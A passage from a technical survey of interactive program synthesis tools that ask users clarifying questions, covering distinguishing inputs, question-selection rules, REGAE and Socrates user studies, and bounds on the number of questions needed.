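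Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a single bug will lead to a question. The check can still reject a good question if the seven inputs don't reveal the difference, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check doesn't prove the answers equivalent. With GPT-5-mini, leaving out the check lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, so the check evidently removed some useful questions too.

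Even CONTRA missed most of the listed questions. These scores also don't measure how well people would answer the questions, since the benchmark supplies the answers. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) similarly assumes that ClarifyCoder, a model trained to ask clarifying questions, gets correct answers. Socrates, the tool by Barnaby and colleagues, also asks in words, but it offers descriptions of behaviours to choose from.

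A clarification can even backfire. Mitsui reports a finding by Richter and Papadakis that models settled on a wrong reading more often after one round of questions than before it, doing so in 37 to 77% of the tasks in altered versions of MBPP. Questions based on differences between samples can miss the point that matters, and the answers may then remove the disagreement without correcting the mistake.

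Mitsui's alternative also uses concrete examples, but it creates disagreements deliberately instead of relying on candidates to differ by chance. A model first lists the points that a request leaves undecided. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there, and the tool looks for an input on which their results differ. The person chooses one of the two results, and the tool stores it with the input as a test that later programs have to pass.

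With each of two models, this produced a distinguishing input for 92.5% of the 40 planted ambiguities. The resulting test also identified the intended choice in 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with the other. In the remaining tasks, the throwaway programs differed in some unintended way or the tool found no usable input. The tasks were small, each had one known ambiguity, and no people took part.

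In ordinary use, the difficulty may be deciding which points to ask about. When Mitsui had a model review the requests for possible ambiguities, it found the planted one in all 30 reviews but typically listed seven points. A person asked to choose between two results for each one might soon stop paying attention.

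## Program synthesis tools that asked such questions before language models

Program synthesis tools search for a program that meets a specification, which in many tools is a few examples. They usually search a small language designed for one kind of task, because a general-purpose language contains too many programs to search. *Synthesis From Examples* (Gulwani, 2016) describes several example-based tools for spreadsheets, one of which is Excel's Flash Fill feature. A user who wants to turn "Adam Smith" into "Smith, A." types the result for a name or two, and the tool finds a program that rewrites the rest of the column.

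A few examples rarely determine which program the user wants. For *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (2020), Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues collected 122 regex tasks from Stack Overflow, each with a description and some examples. The examples alone were enough to solve only 18. A tool can rank the programs that fit the examples and return the simplest, or wait for the user to notice a wrong result and add another example. In 2010, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues published an algorithm that looks for the missing example instead of leaving that to the user.

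### A solver finds two programs and an input that separates them

The 2010 algorithm builds programs from a given library of components, such as addition and subtraction. *Component-based Synthesis Applied to Bitvector Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2010) defines this kind of synthesis as composing straight-line programs, which have no loops, from such a library.

An SMT solver does the searching. This is software that finds values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. The unknowns in the formula describe how the components connect, so each solution is a program. Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, one of the algorithm's four designers, describes a loop that works like this:

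1. Start with one or more inputs and their correct outputs.
2. Have the solver find a program that gives the correct output for every example so far.
3. Have the solver look for another program that also fits the examples but behaves differently, along with an input on which the two programs differ.
4. If the solver finds them, get the correct output for that input, add it to the examples and go back to step 2. If no such program exists, return the program from step 2.

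PICK starts with about four candidates from a language model. Here, every program that the library can express is a candidate. The solver produces two at a time and never lists them all. Each new example eliminates every program that contradicts it, including those the solver has not produced.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) defines step 3 by treating a program as the set of its input-output pairs. Given the examples *X* and a program *c* that contains them all, the solver looks for a different program *c*′ that also contains them. If there is one, it returns *c*′ and an example that belongs to only one of the two. Equivalent programs are the same set, so they never lead to a question.

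### Turning off a run of 1s

Gulwani illustrates the loop with strings of five bits. The task is to change the rightmost unbroken run of 1s to 0s, so that 01011 becomes 01000. The programs treat each string as a binary number *x* and can add to it or subtract from it. They can also combine two strings position by position with `&`, which gives a 1 where both strings have a 1, and `|`, which gives a 1 where at least one of them does.

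The user starts with the example 01011 → 01000. The solver finds two programs that fit it, `(x+1)&(x-1)` and `(x+1)&x`, along with the distinguishing input 00000. Subtracting 1 from 00000 wraps round to 11111, so `(x+1)&(x-1)` returns 00001, while `(x+1)&x` returns 00000. The user answers 00000, since there are no 1s to turn off, and this eliminates `(x+1)&(x-1)`.

The tool asks five more questions. The table shows how `(x+1)&x` does on all seven examples.

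| Input | Correct output | Output of `(x+1)&x` |
|---|---|---|
| 01011 | 01000 | 01000 |
| 00000 | 00000 | 00000 |
| 00101 | 00100 | 00100 |
| 01111 | 00000 | 00000 |
| 00110 | 00000 | 00110 |
| 01100 | 00000 | 01100 |
| 01010 | 01000 | 01010 |

The program `(x+1)&x` turns off a run of 1s only if the run reaches the right-hand end. It fits the first four examples because every run in them reaches that end, but the input 00110 rules it out. After the seventh example, the solver finds `(((x-1)|x)+1)&x`. It finds no other program that fits the examples but behaves differently, so the tool returns this one.

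For the input 01100, the returned program subtracts 1 to get 01011. It combines this with the original to get 01111, which fills in the zeros to the right of the run. Adding 1 gives 10000, and the final `&` with the original gives 00000. Few people would come up with this formula, but anyone who understands the task can answer the questions. The user gave the outputs for 7 of the 32 possible strings, and the limits of the library determined the other 25.

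### When the 2010 algorithm stops

If at least two programs fit the examples but behave differently, the tool asks another question. If all the programs that fit are equivalent, the tool reports success. If none fits, it reports failure, because the library can't express any program that gives all the required outputs.

Seshia explains that a program the tool returns is guaranteed to be correct only if the library can express a correct program. If it can't, the tool may report failure or return a wrong program that fits every example so far.

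A small library shows how both can happen. Suppose it has one component that adds 1 and one that computes `&`, and a program can use each once. If the starting example is 00110 → 00000, no program fits, because the library can turn 00110 only into 00110 or 00111, so the tool correctly reports failure. If the starting example is 01011 → 01000, only `(x+1)&x` fits. The tool returns it without asking any questions, although it is wrong for 00110. The task and library are the same in both cases, so whether the user learns that the library is inadequate depends on which example they happened to start with.

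Further questions can't fix this, because the tool asks only about inputs on which two of its own programs differ, and there are no such inputs once a single program remains. A separate check can catch the error by comparing the final program with a full specification, if there is one. Jha and Seshia describe making this check, which takes more computation, only after distinguishing inputs have eliminated all the programs but one.

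This suits one of the algorithm's first uses, recovering readable code from disguised malicious programs. The tool gets each correct output by running the disguised program. Seshia shows a disguised program that multiplies a number by 45 using a loop and several changing flags. In less than half a second, the tool rebuilt it as four simple lines that multiply by 5 and then by 9. According to Seshia, the number of questions depends on what the code does, and heavier disguise doesn't increase it.

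Someone who knows what they want but hasn't written it down has no specification to check the returned program against. They can try the program on a few more inputs, much as PICK does with its confirming questions, but this checks only those inputs.

Users may also answer a question wrongly. Jha and Seshia assume that every answer is correct, and in the 2010 loop, as in TiCoder, a single wrong answer eliminates the intended program. The tool may then converge on another program, or report that the components are insufficient when the problem was the answer.

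The algorithm also needs programs that a solver can reason about. Zhang and colleagues point out that programs in many domains are hard to translate into logical formulas. They describe an earlier tool, FlashProg, that instead takes its distinguishing inputs from a large document the user supplies. These inputs should look familiar to the user, but FlashProg can't ask about a case that isn't in the document.

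### Choosing the input with the best worst case

The 2010 loop accepts any distinguishing input that the solver finds, but some inputs eliminate far more programs than others. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule called minimax branch, which chooses the input that eliminates the most candidates when the answer is the least helpful one possible for that input.

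They illustrate it with a small language that contains nine different programs. Each takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns 0, *x* or *y*. The table shows what the programs return for three possible inputs.

| Candidate | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | *x* = 0, *y* = 1 | *x* = −1, *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always *x* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* if *x* ≥ 0, otherwise *y* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
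| *x* if *y* ≥ 0, otherwise *y* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *x* if *x* ≤ 0, otherwise *y* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *x* if *y* ≤ 0, otherwise *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The smaller of *x* and *y* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The larger of *x* and *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Most candidates an answer can leave** | 8 | 6 | 4 |

All three are distinguishing inputs, so the 2010 loop could ask about any of them. If it asks about (1, 1) and the answer is 1, eight candidates remain. Asking about (−1, 1) leaves at most four candidates, whatever the answer, so the worst-case rule selects that input.

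Suppose the user wants the smaller number. They answer −1, which leaves four candidates. The input (2, 1) then divides these into two pairs, and the answer 1 leaves "the smaller of *x* and *y*" and "*x* if *x* ≤ 0, otherwise *y*". These differ on (1, 2), so a third answer identifies the program. With poorly chosen inputs, a tool might never identify it. For example, if the tool only tried inputs where *x* is 0 and *y* is 0 or more, it could never separate "the smaller of *x* and *y*" from "always 0".

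The full rule also takes into account how likely each candidate is to be the target. For an input *q* and an answer *a*, let *w*(*q*, *a*) be the total probability of the live candidates that return *a* on *q*. The rule chooses

*q*\* = arg min over *q* of (max over *a* of *w*(*q*, *a*))

The rule chooses the question whose most probable answer has the lowest probability. When all candidates are equally likely and each question has only two possible answers, the rule favors the question that splits the candidates most evenly, as TiCoder's score does.

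Scoring questions only by their worst-case answer can hide differences between them. Suppose "always 0" has a probability of 60% and the other eight candidates have 5% each. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) get the same score, because the worst case for both is the answer 0, which has a probability of 60%. But if the answer isn't 0, (1, 1) leaves eight candidates, while (−1, 1) leaves four. Expected information gain, the measure that APEL uses, would favour (−1, 1).

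Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) independently took an information-based approach to the same problem in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*. Their group included two designers of the 2010 algorithm, and they had a practical motive, since companies were already building synthesis from examples into products. They showed that finding the best questions is hard in general. Ji and colleagues also proved that finding the strategy with the fewest expected questions is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Both groups therefore choose one good question at a time instead of planning the whole sequence.

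### SampleSy estimates the split from a few programs

Choosing even one question can take too much computation. If *x* and *y* are 32-bit numbers, the nine-program example has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs and 2³² possible answers. Checking every combination of program, input and answer would take 9 × 2⁹⁶ steps, and realistic languages contain far more than nine programs.

SampleSy, the first of two algorithms by Ji and colleagues, applies the worst-case rule to a random sample of the live candidates. It uses a solver to find the smallest *t* for which some input makes at most *t* of the sampled programs give the same answer. Suppose the sample contains "always 0", "always *y*" and "*x* if *y* ≥ 0, otherwise *y*". On the input (−1, 1), they return 0, 1 and −1. All three answers differ, so *t* is 1, the smallest possible value.

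An unlucky sample can lead to a weak question, but it doesn't make SampleSy stop too early. A separate process checks whether any two of all the remaining candidates still differ, and SampleSy keeps asking questions until none do. This check and the sampling both run in the background while the user thinks about the current question.

In tests on 166 tasks, choosing questions at random took 38.5% more questions than SampleSy for program repair and 13.9% more for string manipulation. Even with the worst-case rule, some tasks needed as many as 18 questions, which is a lot for a person to answer.

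Ji and colleagues therefore built a second algorithm, EpsSy, which accepts a small risk of returning the wrong program. If the user allows a 5% risk, EpsSy can stop as soon as one program has a probability above 95%. It can also start with a synthesis tool's best guess and choose questions likely to show if it is wrong. Suppose the guess is "always 0" and the sample is the one above. Two of the three sampled programs disagree with the guess on (−1, 1), so if the guess is wrong, it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing that question. A wrong guess would pass three independent, equally hard questions only about 4% of the time.

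Choosing questions at random required 54.4% more questions than EpsSy for program repair and 35.0% more for string manipulation. EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.6% of cases overall. The same idea might work well with language models, whose first answer is often right and could serve as the guess. The tool would need a good estimate of how often that answer is right and how often people answer questions wrongly.

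LearnSy, a later method, adds a probabilistic model of which programs are likely to behave alike. It uses this model to estimate how well an input would divide the candidates instead of calculating this exactly.

Much of this machinery is unnecessary when a language model supplies four or five candidates, because the sample can be the whole list. SampleSy's search for the smallest *t* would still be useful in notations a solver can handle. It could help PICK, for example, find strings that divide the candidates more evenly.

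### REGAE provides strings when the user asks for them

REGAE, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, leaves more of the work to the user. The user starts with a few strings that the regex should match and a few that it shouldn't, and REGAE finds up to five regexes that fit. It writes them in a notation with named operations, such as `optional` and `star`, to make them easier to read.

The user can then steer the search by adding more strings or by marking parts of a regex that the next results should include or avoid. They can also mark characters in their own examples, for instance to keep a plus sign fixed but allow any digits after it. If they select a regex, they can ask for strings similar to their examples or for corner cases, and REGAE shows which of these the regex matches.

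When a user selects two regexes, REGAE shows strings that one accepts and the other rejects. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a data scientist named Alex wants to match phone numbers that may start with a plus sign. Two of the resulting regexes look plausible, but one uses `optional` and the other `star`, and he is not sure how they differ. The strings show that the regex with `star` also accepts several plus signs in a row, so he rejects it.

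Like PICK, REGAE computes the set of strings that only the first regex matches and the set that only the second matches. It represents each set as an automaton and generates strings until they cover every transition between its states. This can reveal several ways the two regexes differ, whereas PICK shows only two strings at a time, but users also have more strings to look through. Five of the twelve people in the user study suggested showing a small, representative selection instead.

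### The REGAE user study

The twelve participants were computer science students at Harvard. Six had used regexes only a few times, one had never heard of them, and five were familiar with them. Each solved one task with the full version of REGAE and another with a basic version, and had 15 minutes per task. In the basic version, they could add their own strings and mark parts of a regex, but they couldn't mark characters in their examples or ask for generated strings.

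| Measure | Full REGAE | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who found a correct regex | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average rounds of synthesis | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Average time in minutes | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Confidence in the result (7-point scale) | 7 | 3.5 |

The difference in time was significant (p = 0.0011) and probably understates the real gap, because the researchers counted anyone who ran out of time as taking 15 minutes. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with the full version.

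It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the generated strings, because the full version also added character marking, which all twelve participants named as the feature they appreciated most. The marks specify how REGAE should generalise from an example, which improves the regexes it produces. Seven participants reused generated strings as new examples, so the strings evidently helped some people find errors. But the study didn't separately test the strings that distinguish two regexes, which are the feature closest to PICK.

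In a further test, one of the researchers used REGAE to solve 20 more Stack Overflow tasks, averaging about six minutes each. The researcher knew the tool well and could compare the results with the accepted answers, so this shows what REGAE can do for an expert. The researcher still found it tedious to keep reading new regexes, which often became overcomplicated after three or four rounds.

PICK's users don't have to do this reading, as Prasad and colleagues point out, and PICK also chooses the comparisons itself. A REGAE user has to ask for each comparison, and someone who doesn't notice that two regexes might differ has no reason to select them.

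REGAE has an advantage over PICK when none of the current regexes is right, because it searches for new ones after each round. In PICK, the candidates stay the same until the developer revises the request. But REGAE's search can fail because the user's examples contradict each other or because the task is too hard to solve in the time allowed. The user sees only that the search failed, so they can't tell whether to correct an example or simplify the task. Zhang and colleagues list this among REGAE's main limitations.

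## Socrates: choosing between described behaviours

Most of the tools described so far ask about one concrete input at a time. Barnaby and colleagues argue that this works badly for large tables, nested data and crowded photographs, because people find such inputs tedious to label and easily mislabel them. Their tool Socrates, presented at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2026, asks about described behaviours instead. Their results are the strongest challenge yet to asking about concrete examples, though the data they used is much harder to judge than PICK's short strings.

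### A class of inputs and a choice of outcomes

A Socrates question has a precondition, which describes a class of inputs, and several postconditions, which describe possible outputs. In the example about tables, the precondition is that the table has several rows for the same user. If Ana has two records from 1 May and one from 2 May, the postconditions describe outputs with one row for her (one per user), two rows (one per user and date) or three rows (one per original record).

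The user's answer applies to every table in the class. A Hoare triple, written {φ} *P* {ψ}, means that whenever an input meets the precondition φ, the output of program *P* meets the postcondition ψ. When the user picks an option, Socrates eliminates every candidate for which that option's triple is false.

Barnaby and colleagues require two things of a question:

- Mutual exclusion: no live candidate satisfies the triples of two different options.
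- Coverage: every live candidate satisfies the triple of at least one option.

Together, these conditions put each candidate under exactly one option. Coverage can be hard to satisfy. For example, a candidate that returns one row per user for short tables and one row per record for long ones satisfies none of the three options for the whole class, so Socrates would have to ask a different question. Coverage also applies only to the candidates, so it doesn't guarantee that any option is what the user wants.

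Disambiguation power measures how much a question is certain to achieve:

disambiguation power = 1 − (candidates in the largest group) / (all live candidates)

In an example from Barnaby and colleagues, Alice wants to blur every face except her own. The question she gets describes an imaginary photo of three people. Alice is blonde and smiling. Person X is smiling but not blonde, and stands furthest to the left. Person Y is blonde but not smiling. Alice has to say who should remain unblurred.

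| Candidate | Who remains unblurred | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone who is not furthest left | X | None of the above |

The largest group contains one of the four candidates, so the disambiguation power is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and any answer eliminates three-quarters of the candidates. If eight of ten candidates fell under the same option, the power would be 0.2. This is Ji and colleagues' worst-case rule, with all candidates equally likely.

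### How Socrates builds a question

Socrates repeats these steps until all the live candidates are equivalent:

1. For each pair of live candidates, find conditions on the input that guarantee different outputs.
2. Combine some of these conditions into a precondition. Each pair that it separates adds to its score, and each condition it contains lowers the score.
3. Work out what each candidate does under that precondition, and group the candidates that behave the same.
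4. Merge the groups into at most four of roughly equal size, and find a short postcondition that separates each one from the others.
5. Have a language model, GPT-4o, put the question into words.
6. Keep only the candidates in the group that the user chooses.

Barnaby and colleagues illustrate step 2 with three programs that brighten faces in photos. The first brightens faces with brown hair, the second smiling faces, and the third faces above a guitar. Suppose a photo contains two objects, an unsmiling face with brown hair and something other than a guitar. Only the first program brightens the face, so this description separates it from the other two.

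A smiling blonde face above a guitar would distinguish the same pairs of programs, because only the first program would leave it unchanged. But that description takes five conditions instead of four, so Socrates chooses the simpler description. Neither photo distinguishes the second program from the third, so Socrates may need another question to do that.

Another of their examples illustrates steps 3 and 4. Three programs add a column containing the sum of a table's first two columns. The first keeps every row, the second removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and the third removes rows with a zero there. Socrates describes a table with two rows and two columns, with −1 and 0 in the first column, and offers these options:

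- The output has two rows.
- The output has one row, which starts with 0.
- The output has one row, which starts with −1.

All three programs compute the sums, so the options leave them out. Someone asked to write out the whole output would have to calculate them and could get one wrong.

This question is close to a concrete example, because it gives the size of the table and the numbers in the first column and leaves only the second column open. Alice's question also describes one particular scene. The question about rows per user is much more general, so "described behaviours" range from rules to examples that omit irrelevant details.

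Barnaby and colleagues prove that this loop always ends with a program equivalent to the target if the target is among a finite set of candidates and the user answers every question correctly. This is because a correct answer never eliminates the target, and each question eliminates at least one other candidate as long as some candidates differ.

Socrates may not choose the best possible questions. Searching for the precondition and the options together would take too much computation, so it fixes the precondition first, which can cause it to miss a better question. It also chooses each question using a random sample of the remaining candidates.

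### Results with an oracle

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks of four kinds. Two kinds involved transforming tables or JSON, a text format for nested data. The other two involved editing photos or finding photos that fit a description, using programs that recognise people and objects with neural networks.

Each task started with two examples and a set of candidates that fitted both. The average number of candidates ranged from 50 for tables to about 1,100 for photo editing, and the target was always among them. An oracle answered the questions. A result counted as correct only if the final program behaved like the target on all possible inputs, which the researchers checked by hand. They ran the experiment five times with different starting examples, and the table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

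| Tasks | Number | Socrates | SampleSy | LearnSy | SmartLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 80 | 100% | 80.3% | 78.5% | – |
| JSON | 15 | 100% | 62.7% | 64.0% | – |
| Tables and JSON together | 95 | 100% | 77.5% | 76.2% | – |
| Photo editing | 37 | 100% | – | – | 84.9% |
| Photo search | 25 | 100% | – | – | 86.4% |
| Both photo tasks together | 62 | 100% | – | – | 85.5% |

The tools SampleSy and LearnSy choose an input by how well it divides the candidate programs, then ask the user for the output on that input. SmartLabel adapts SampleSy to programs that contain neural networks.

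The perfect score is not very surprising, because with an oracle and the target on the list, Socrates is proven to succeed unless it runs out of time or hits one of its practical limits. The test shows that the implementation works on realistic tasks, but it doesn't measure how often a person with their own request would get the right program.

The failures of the other three tools are more informative. These tools choose their questions from a fixed pool of inputs, which contained 75 tables on average for the table tasks and about 260 photos for the photo tasks. They stop when the remaining candidates give the same output for every input in the pool, and then return one of those candidates at random.

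If no table in the pool has a negative number in its first column, the program that keeps every row and the one that removes rows with negative numbers agree on every table the tool can ask about. If both remain at the end, the tool may return the wrong one, even though the user has made no mistakes. In most of the failures, the tool settled on the wrong program in this way.

A larger pool would reveal more differences, but choosing a question from it would take longer. Barnaby and colleagues used the largest pools that still let every tool produce a question within ten seconds.

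### How much the fixed pool matters

SmartLabel's earlier test gives an idea of the size of this problem. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool, which is designed to handle mistakes in image recognition. In one example, the user wants to crop everyone holding a baseball bat out of a set of photos. The neural network misses one of the bats, so the correct program produces the wrong output for that photo. When the user supplies the right output, an ordinary tool eliminates the correct program because the two outputs don't match.

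SmartLabel avoids this by working with sets of possible readings. Suppose a program counts the numbers above 5 in a handwritten list. The network reads the first digit as 3 and the last as 7, but the second could be 0 or 8 and the third 6 or 9. The count is 2 or 3, so SmartLabel keeps the program if the user gives either answer. It can also prompt the user to read a single digit, which is much easier than working out the output for a whole list.

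On 112 tasks, SmartLabel returned the right program in 98.4% of runs, compared with 65.0% for SampleSy and 58.0% for LearnSy. A program counted as right if it matched the target on the fixed pool. By task type, SmartLabel solved 95.7% of the photo-editing tasks and 99.2% of the photo-search tasks. In the 2026 test, which required the right behaviour on all inputs, it scored 11 percentage points lower on photo editing and 13 points lower on photo search. The two tests also used different sets of candidates and time limits, so the fixed pool may not explain the whole drop.

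Which standard is fairer depends on what the user wants. Someone editing one wedding album doesn't need a program that works on other people's photos, and SmartLabel would nearly always give them the right result. But a user who plans to run the program on next year's photos needs the stricter standard.

Socrates avoids the recognition problem during questioning because the description specifies who is smiling and where they stand. But the finished program still uses the neural network, so Alice could choose the right program and find her own face blurred in a photo where the network fails to recognise her.

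A tool can ask about concrete examples without relying on a fixed pool. PICK computes its strings from the candidates, and APEL builds new databases. Barnaby and colleagues acknowledge that a solver can generate suitable inputs when the data are simple, such as numbers or strings, but they know of no reliable way to generate a photo that meets a set of logical conditions. Socrates avoids this problem by describing the photo in words, which gives it a clear advantage for complex data that it doesn't have for regexes.

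### Choosing an option compared with producing an output

Barnaby and colleagues recruited 18 computer science students to find out how well people answer these questions. Each student did three of the four kinds of task, using Socrates for one task of each kind and an older tool for another. The older tool was SampleSy for tables and JSON, and SmartLabel for photos. Participants read a short description, saw an example and had two minutes to ask about the task before the questions began.

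| Tasks | Correct, Socrates | Correct, older tool | Seconds per answer, Socrates | Seconds per answer, older tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall accuracy gap was 24 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, and was highly significant. Times were similar and differed significantly only for tables, where participants using the older tool had to type out the whole output.

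Guessing explains little of the gap, even though a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a guessed table is almost certainly wrong. If participants had guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they would still have had to know about 85% of the answers to reach 88.5%.

The mistakes with the older tools show how hard it can be to produce an output. One participant miscounted the messages for an address in a table. In a photo task, the correct answer was a small bicycle in the background, out of focus and partly hidden. One person selected nothing, and another selected two different objects.

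At least one of the JSON answers may have come from a different reading of the task. The participant had to build a list that maps each object's name to its id, and one object had no id. The correct program listed that object with an empty value, but the participant left it out. The part of the task description that Barnaby and colleagues print doesn't mention missing ids, so unless the accompanying example settled this, leaving the object out seems reasonable. A good question would have been whether to list objects that have no id.

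The study compares choosing an option with producing an output, so it doesn't test the kind of question people answer in PICK or TiCoder. With the older tools, people had to write tables and JSON or select objects in a photo. Nobody accepted or rejected a short example, or chose between finished outputs as APEL's annotators do. Fakhoury and colleagues also saw better results when people judged a proposed output than when they wrote one, although that difference wasn't significant. Some of Socrates's lead may therefore come from giving people options, whether those options describe a behaviour or show a result.

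A fairer test of described behaviours would show the same options as descriptions and as examples. For the question about rows per user, one group could read the three descriptions, and another could see Ana's three records and the three possible outputs. The examples might well do better, because two of the options differ only if a user has more than one record on the same date, which is easy to miss in the description but obvious in a table.

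The study also measured individual answers, not finished programs. Like TiCoder, Socrates has an elimination threshold of one. If people answer 88.5% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the target remains a candidate after four questions in about 61% of runs. With the older tools' 64.1%, all four answers would be right in about 17% of runs. Even with Socrates, users would often end up with the wrong program. Counting votes, as PICK does, might help but would require more questions.

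A wrong choice is also hard to diagnose. Barnaby and colleagues point out that it shows nothing about the person's reasoning, whereas an incorrect output often reveals what they misunderstood.

### What the approach costs

In PICK, the user judges the same string that the software runs through the candidates. In Socrates, the user answers a question that GPT-4o has translated from logic into words, and nothing formally checks the translation. If GPT-4o turned "at least one row" into "exactly one row", the user could answer the written question correctly and still eliminate the target.

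Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible because the questions use a small, fixed vocabulary that language models translate reliably. The user study gives this view some support, since mistranslations would have led to wrong answers and participants got only 11.5% of the questions wrong, whatever the cause.

The questions can also be long. The logical formula for the average precondition had 21 elements, and the one for the average postcondition had 7. Socrates searches for short postconditions, and replacing that search with a simpler method made them almost three times as long. Even so, Alice has to keep three imaginary people and their attributes in mind to answer one question.

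Socrates is also limited when programs contain loops. To compare such programs, it unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body, and its guarantee holds only up to that number of iterations. If it unrolls a loop five times, for example, it may treat two candidates as equivalent although they behave differently from the sixth row onwards. The researchers compensated by checking the final programs themselves, but the people Socrates is meant to help often can't do that.

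Someone also has to prepare Socrates for each new kind of task by providing a source of candidates, software that can analyse them, and two sets of predicates, the basic conditions from which it builds its questions. For photo editing, the predicates for inputs include "this object is a person" and "these two objects are next to each other", and those for outputs include "this object is blurred". The initial sets needn't be complete, because Socrates can add predicates that it finds while comparing candidates.

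Barnaby and colleagues say that building these sets is straightforward because the small languages they used already contain most of the conditions. That seems right for photo editing, where a program can do little except select objects and change them. Building them would be much harder for Python, where a function can do almost anything and there is no short list of conditions that users would recognise.

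CONTRA doesn't need such predicates, because a language model writes its questions. This makes CONTRA much easier to apply to new tasks, but it can miss important questions. Fang and colleagues report that, averaged over four models, the questions that passed its checks covered only about half of those that annotators had listed, even before the limit of five questions per task. Socrates, like APEL, relies on differences between the candidates, so it can't ask about a choice that every candidate makes the same way.

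## How many answers it takes to reach one program

How many answers a tool needs to reach one program depends on the number of candidates, how well the available inputs divide them, and how many wrong answers the tool allows for. In the simplest case, the answers come from an oracle, which makes no mistakes.

### Limits when every answer is right

Suppose a tool has *N* candidates, no two equivalent, and one is the target. Each question shows a distinguishing input and gets a yes or a no. After *k* questions there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each of the *N* possible targets needs its own sequence. Any method therefore needs at least log₂ *N* questions, rounded up, to guarantee success, which is two for four candidates and four for nine.

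The upper limit is *N* − 1 questions to leave only the target. Each distinguishing input splits the remaining candidates into two groups, so either answer eliminates at least one candidate.

Which of these limits is more realistic depends on the candidates. Suppose eight regexes for passwords differ only in the minimum length, from one character to eight. A four-character password splits them four against four, and three such questions are enough to find the right one. Now suppose eight regexes each match a different product code and nothing else. A person who rejects a code eliminates only one regex, so it can take seven questions to find the right one.

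*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a method that always asks about the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, much as TiCoder does with its tests. It shows when a nearly even split must exist. In the password example, none of the eight regexes matches the empty string, and all of them match a string of eight characters. Each added character makes one more regex match, so a string of four characters splits them evenly.

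In general, Nowak proved that the method needs at most

⌈log *N* / log(1/λ)⌉ questions, where λ = max((1 + *c*)/2, (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2))

Here *k* is the number of candidates whose result can change at one step between neighbouring inputs. The number *c* is 0 if some mix of inputs makes every candidate return yes half the time, and it approaches 1 if no mix comes close to that. For the passwords, *k* is 1 and *c* is 0, so λ is 2/3. The formula gives six questions for eight candidates, twice as many as necessary, but only 35 for a million. For the product codes, *c* is 0.75 with eight candidates and gets closer to 1 as the list grows, so the guarantee is useless.

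Offering more options per question can reduce the number of answers needed. If each question has four options, as in Socrates, the lower limit for *N* candidates is log₄ *N* answers. A thousand candidates then need at least five answers in the worst case, compared with ten for yes-or-no questions.

### Counting downvotes

PICK needs more answers because it normally eliminates a candidate only after two downvotes. We calculated the following limit for voting ourselves; it is not a result from the PICK paper.

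Suppose there are *N* candidate programs, and each drops out when it reaches *t* downvotes. If a question separates two live candidates, a yes or no answer downvotes at least one of them. While at least two candidates are live, two of them have at most *t* − 1 downvotes each, and the other *N* − 2 have at most *t* each. The total is therefore at most 2(*t* − 1) + (*N* − 2)*t* = *Nt* − 2, so at most one candidate can be live after *Nt* − 1 such answers. For four candidates and a threshold of two, the limit is seven answers.

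This holds even if some of the answers are wrong. If all the answers are correct and the target is among the candidates, the target gets no downvotes, so (*N* − 1)*t* answers are enough, or six in this example. A run can take all six. For example, if four candidates each match words that start with a different letter, every rejected word downvotes only one of them.

Better inputs shorten the worst case. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once. Setting the threshold at two creates the same problem, because it allows one contradiction per candidate. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof that the answer is 25, compared with 20 if no lies are allowed.

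For an even number of candidates *N*, the number of questions needed is the smallest *q* for which *N*(*q* + 1) ≤ 2^*q*. Each candidate has *q* + 1 possible sequences of answers, one with no lie and *q* with a single lie, and no two candidates can share a sequence. Four candidates need five questions, because four questions allow only 16 of the 20 sequences required, while five allow 32 and only 24 are required.

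Tolerating more mistakes requires more questions, but only a few more if the questions can split the candidates in any way. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) cites a result in which each additional mistake adds roughly log₂ log₂ *N* questions when the number of candidates, *N*, is large. For a million candidates, that is between four and five questions per mistake.

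### More answers than the limit

Prasad and colleagues report how many traces people judged in the LTL study, where the elimination threshold was two. The table compares the median counts with the two worst-case figures.

| Problem | Candidates | Worst case, ideal questions | Limit, any distinguishing questions | Median, people who got it right | Median, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlue | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
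| RedOnOff | 7 | 6 | 13 | 16 | 10 |
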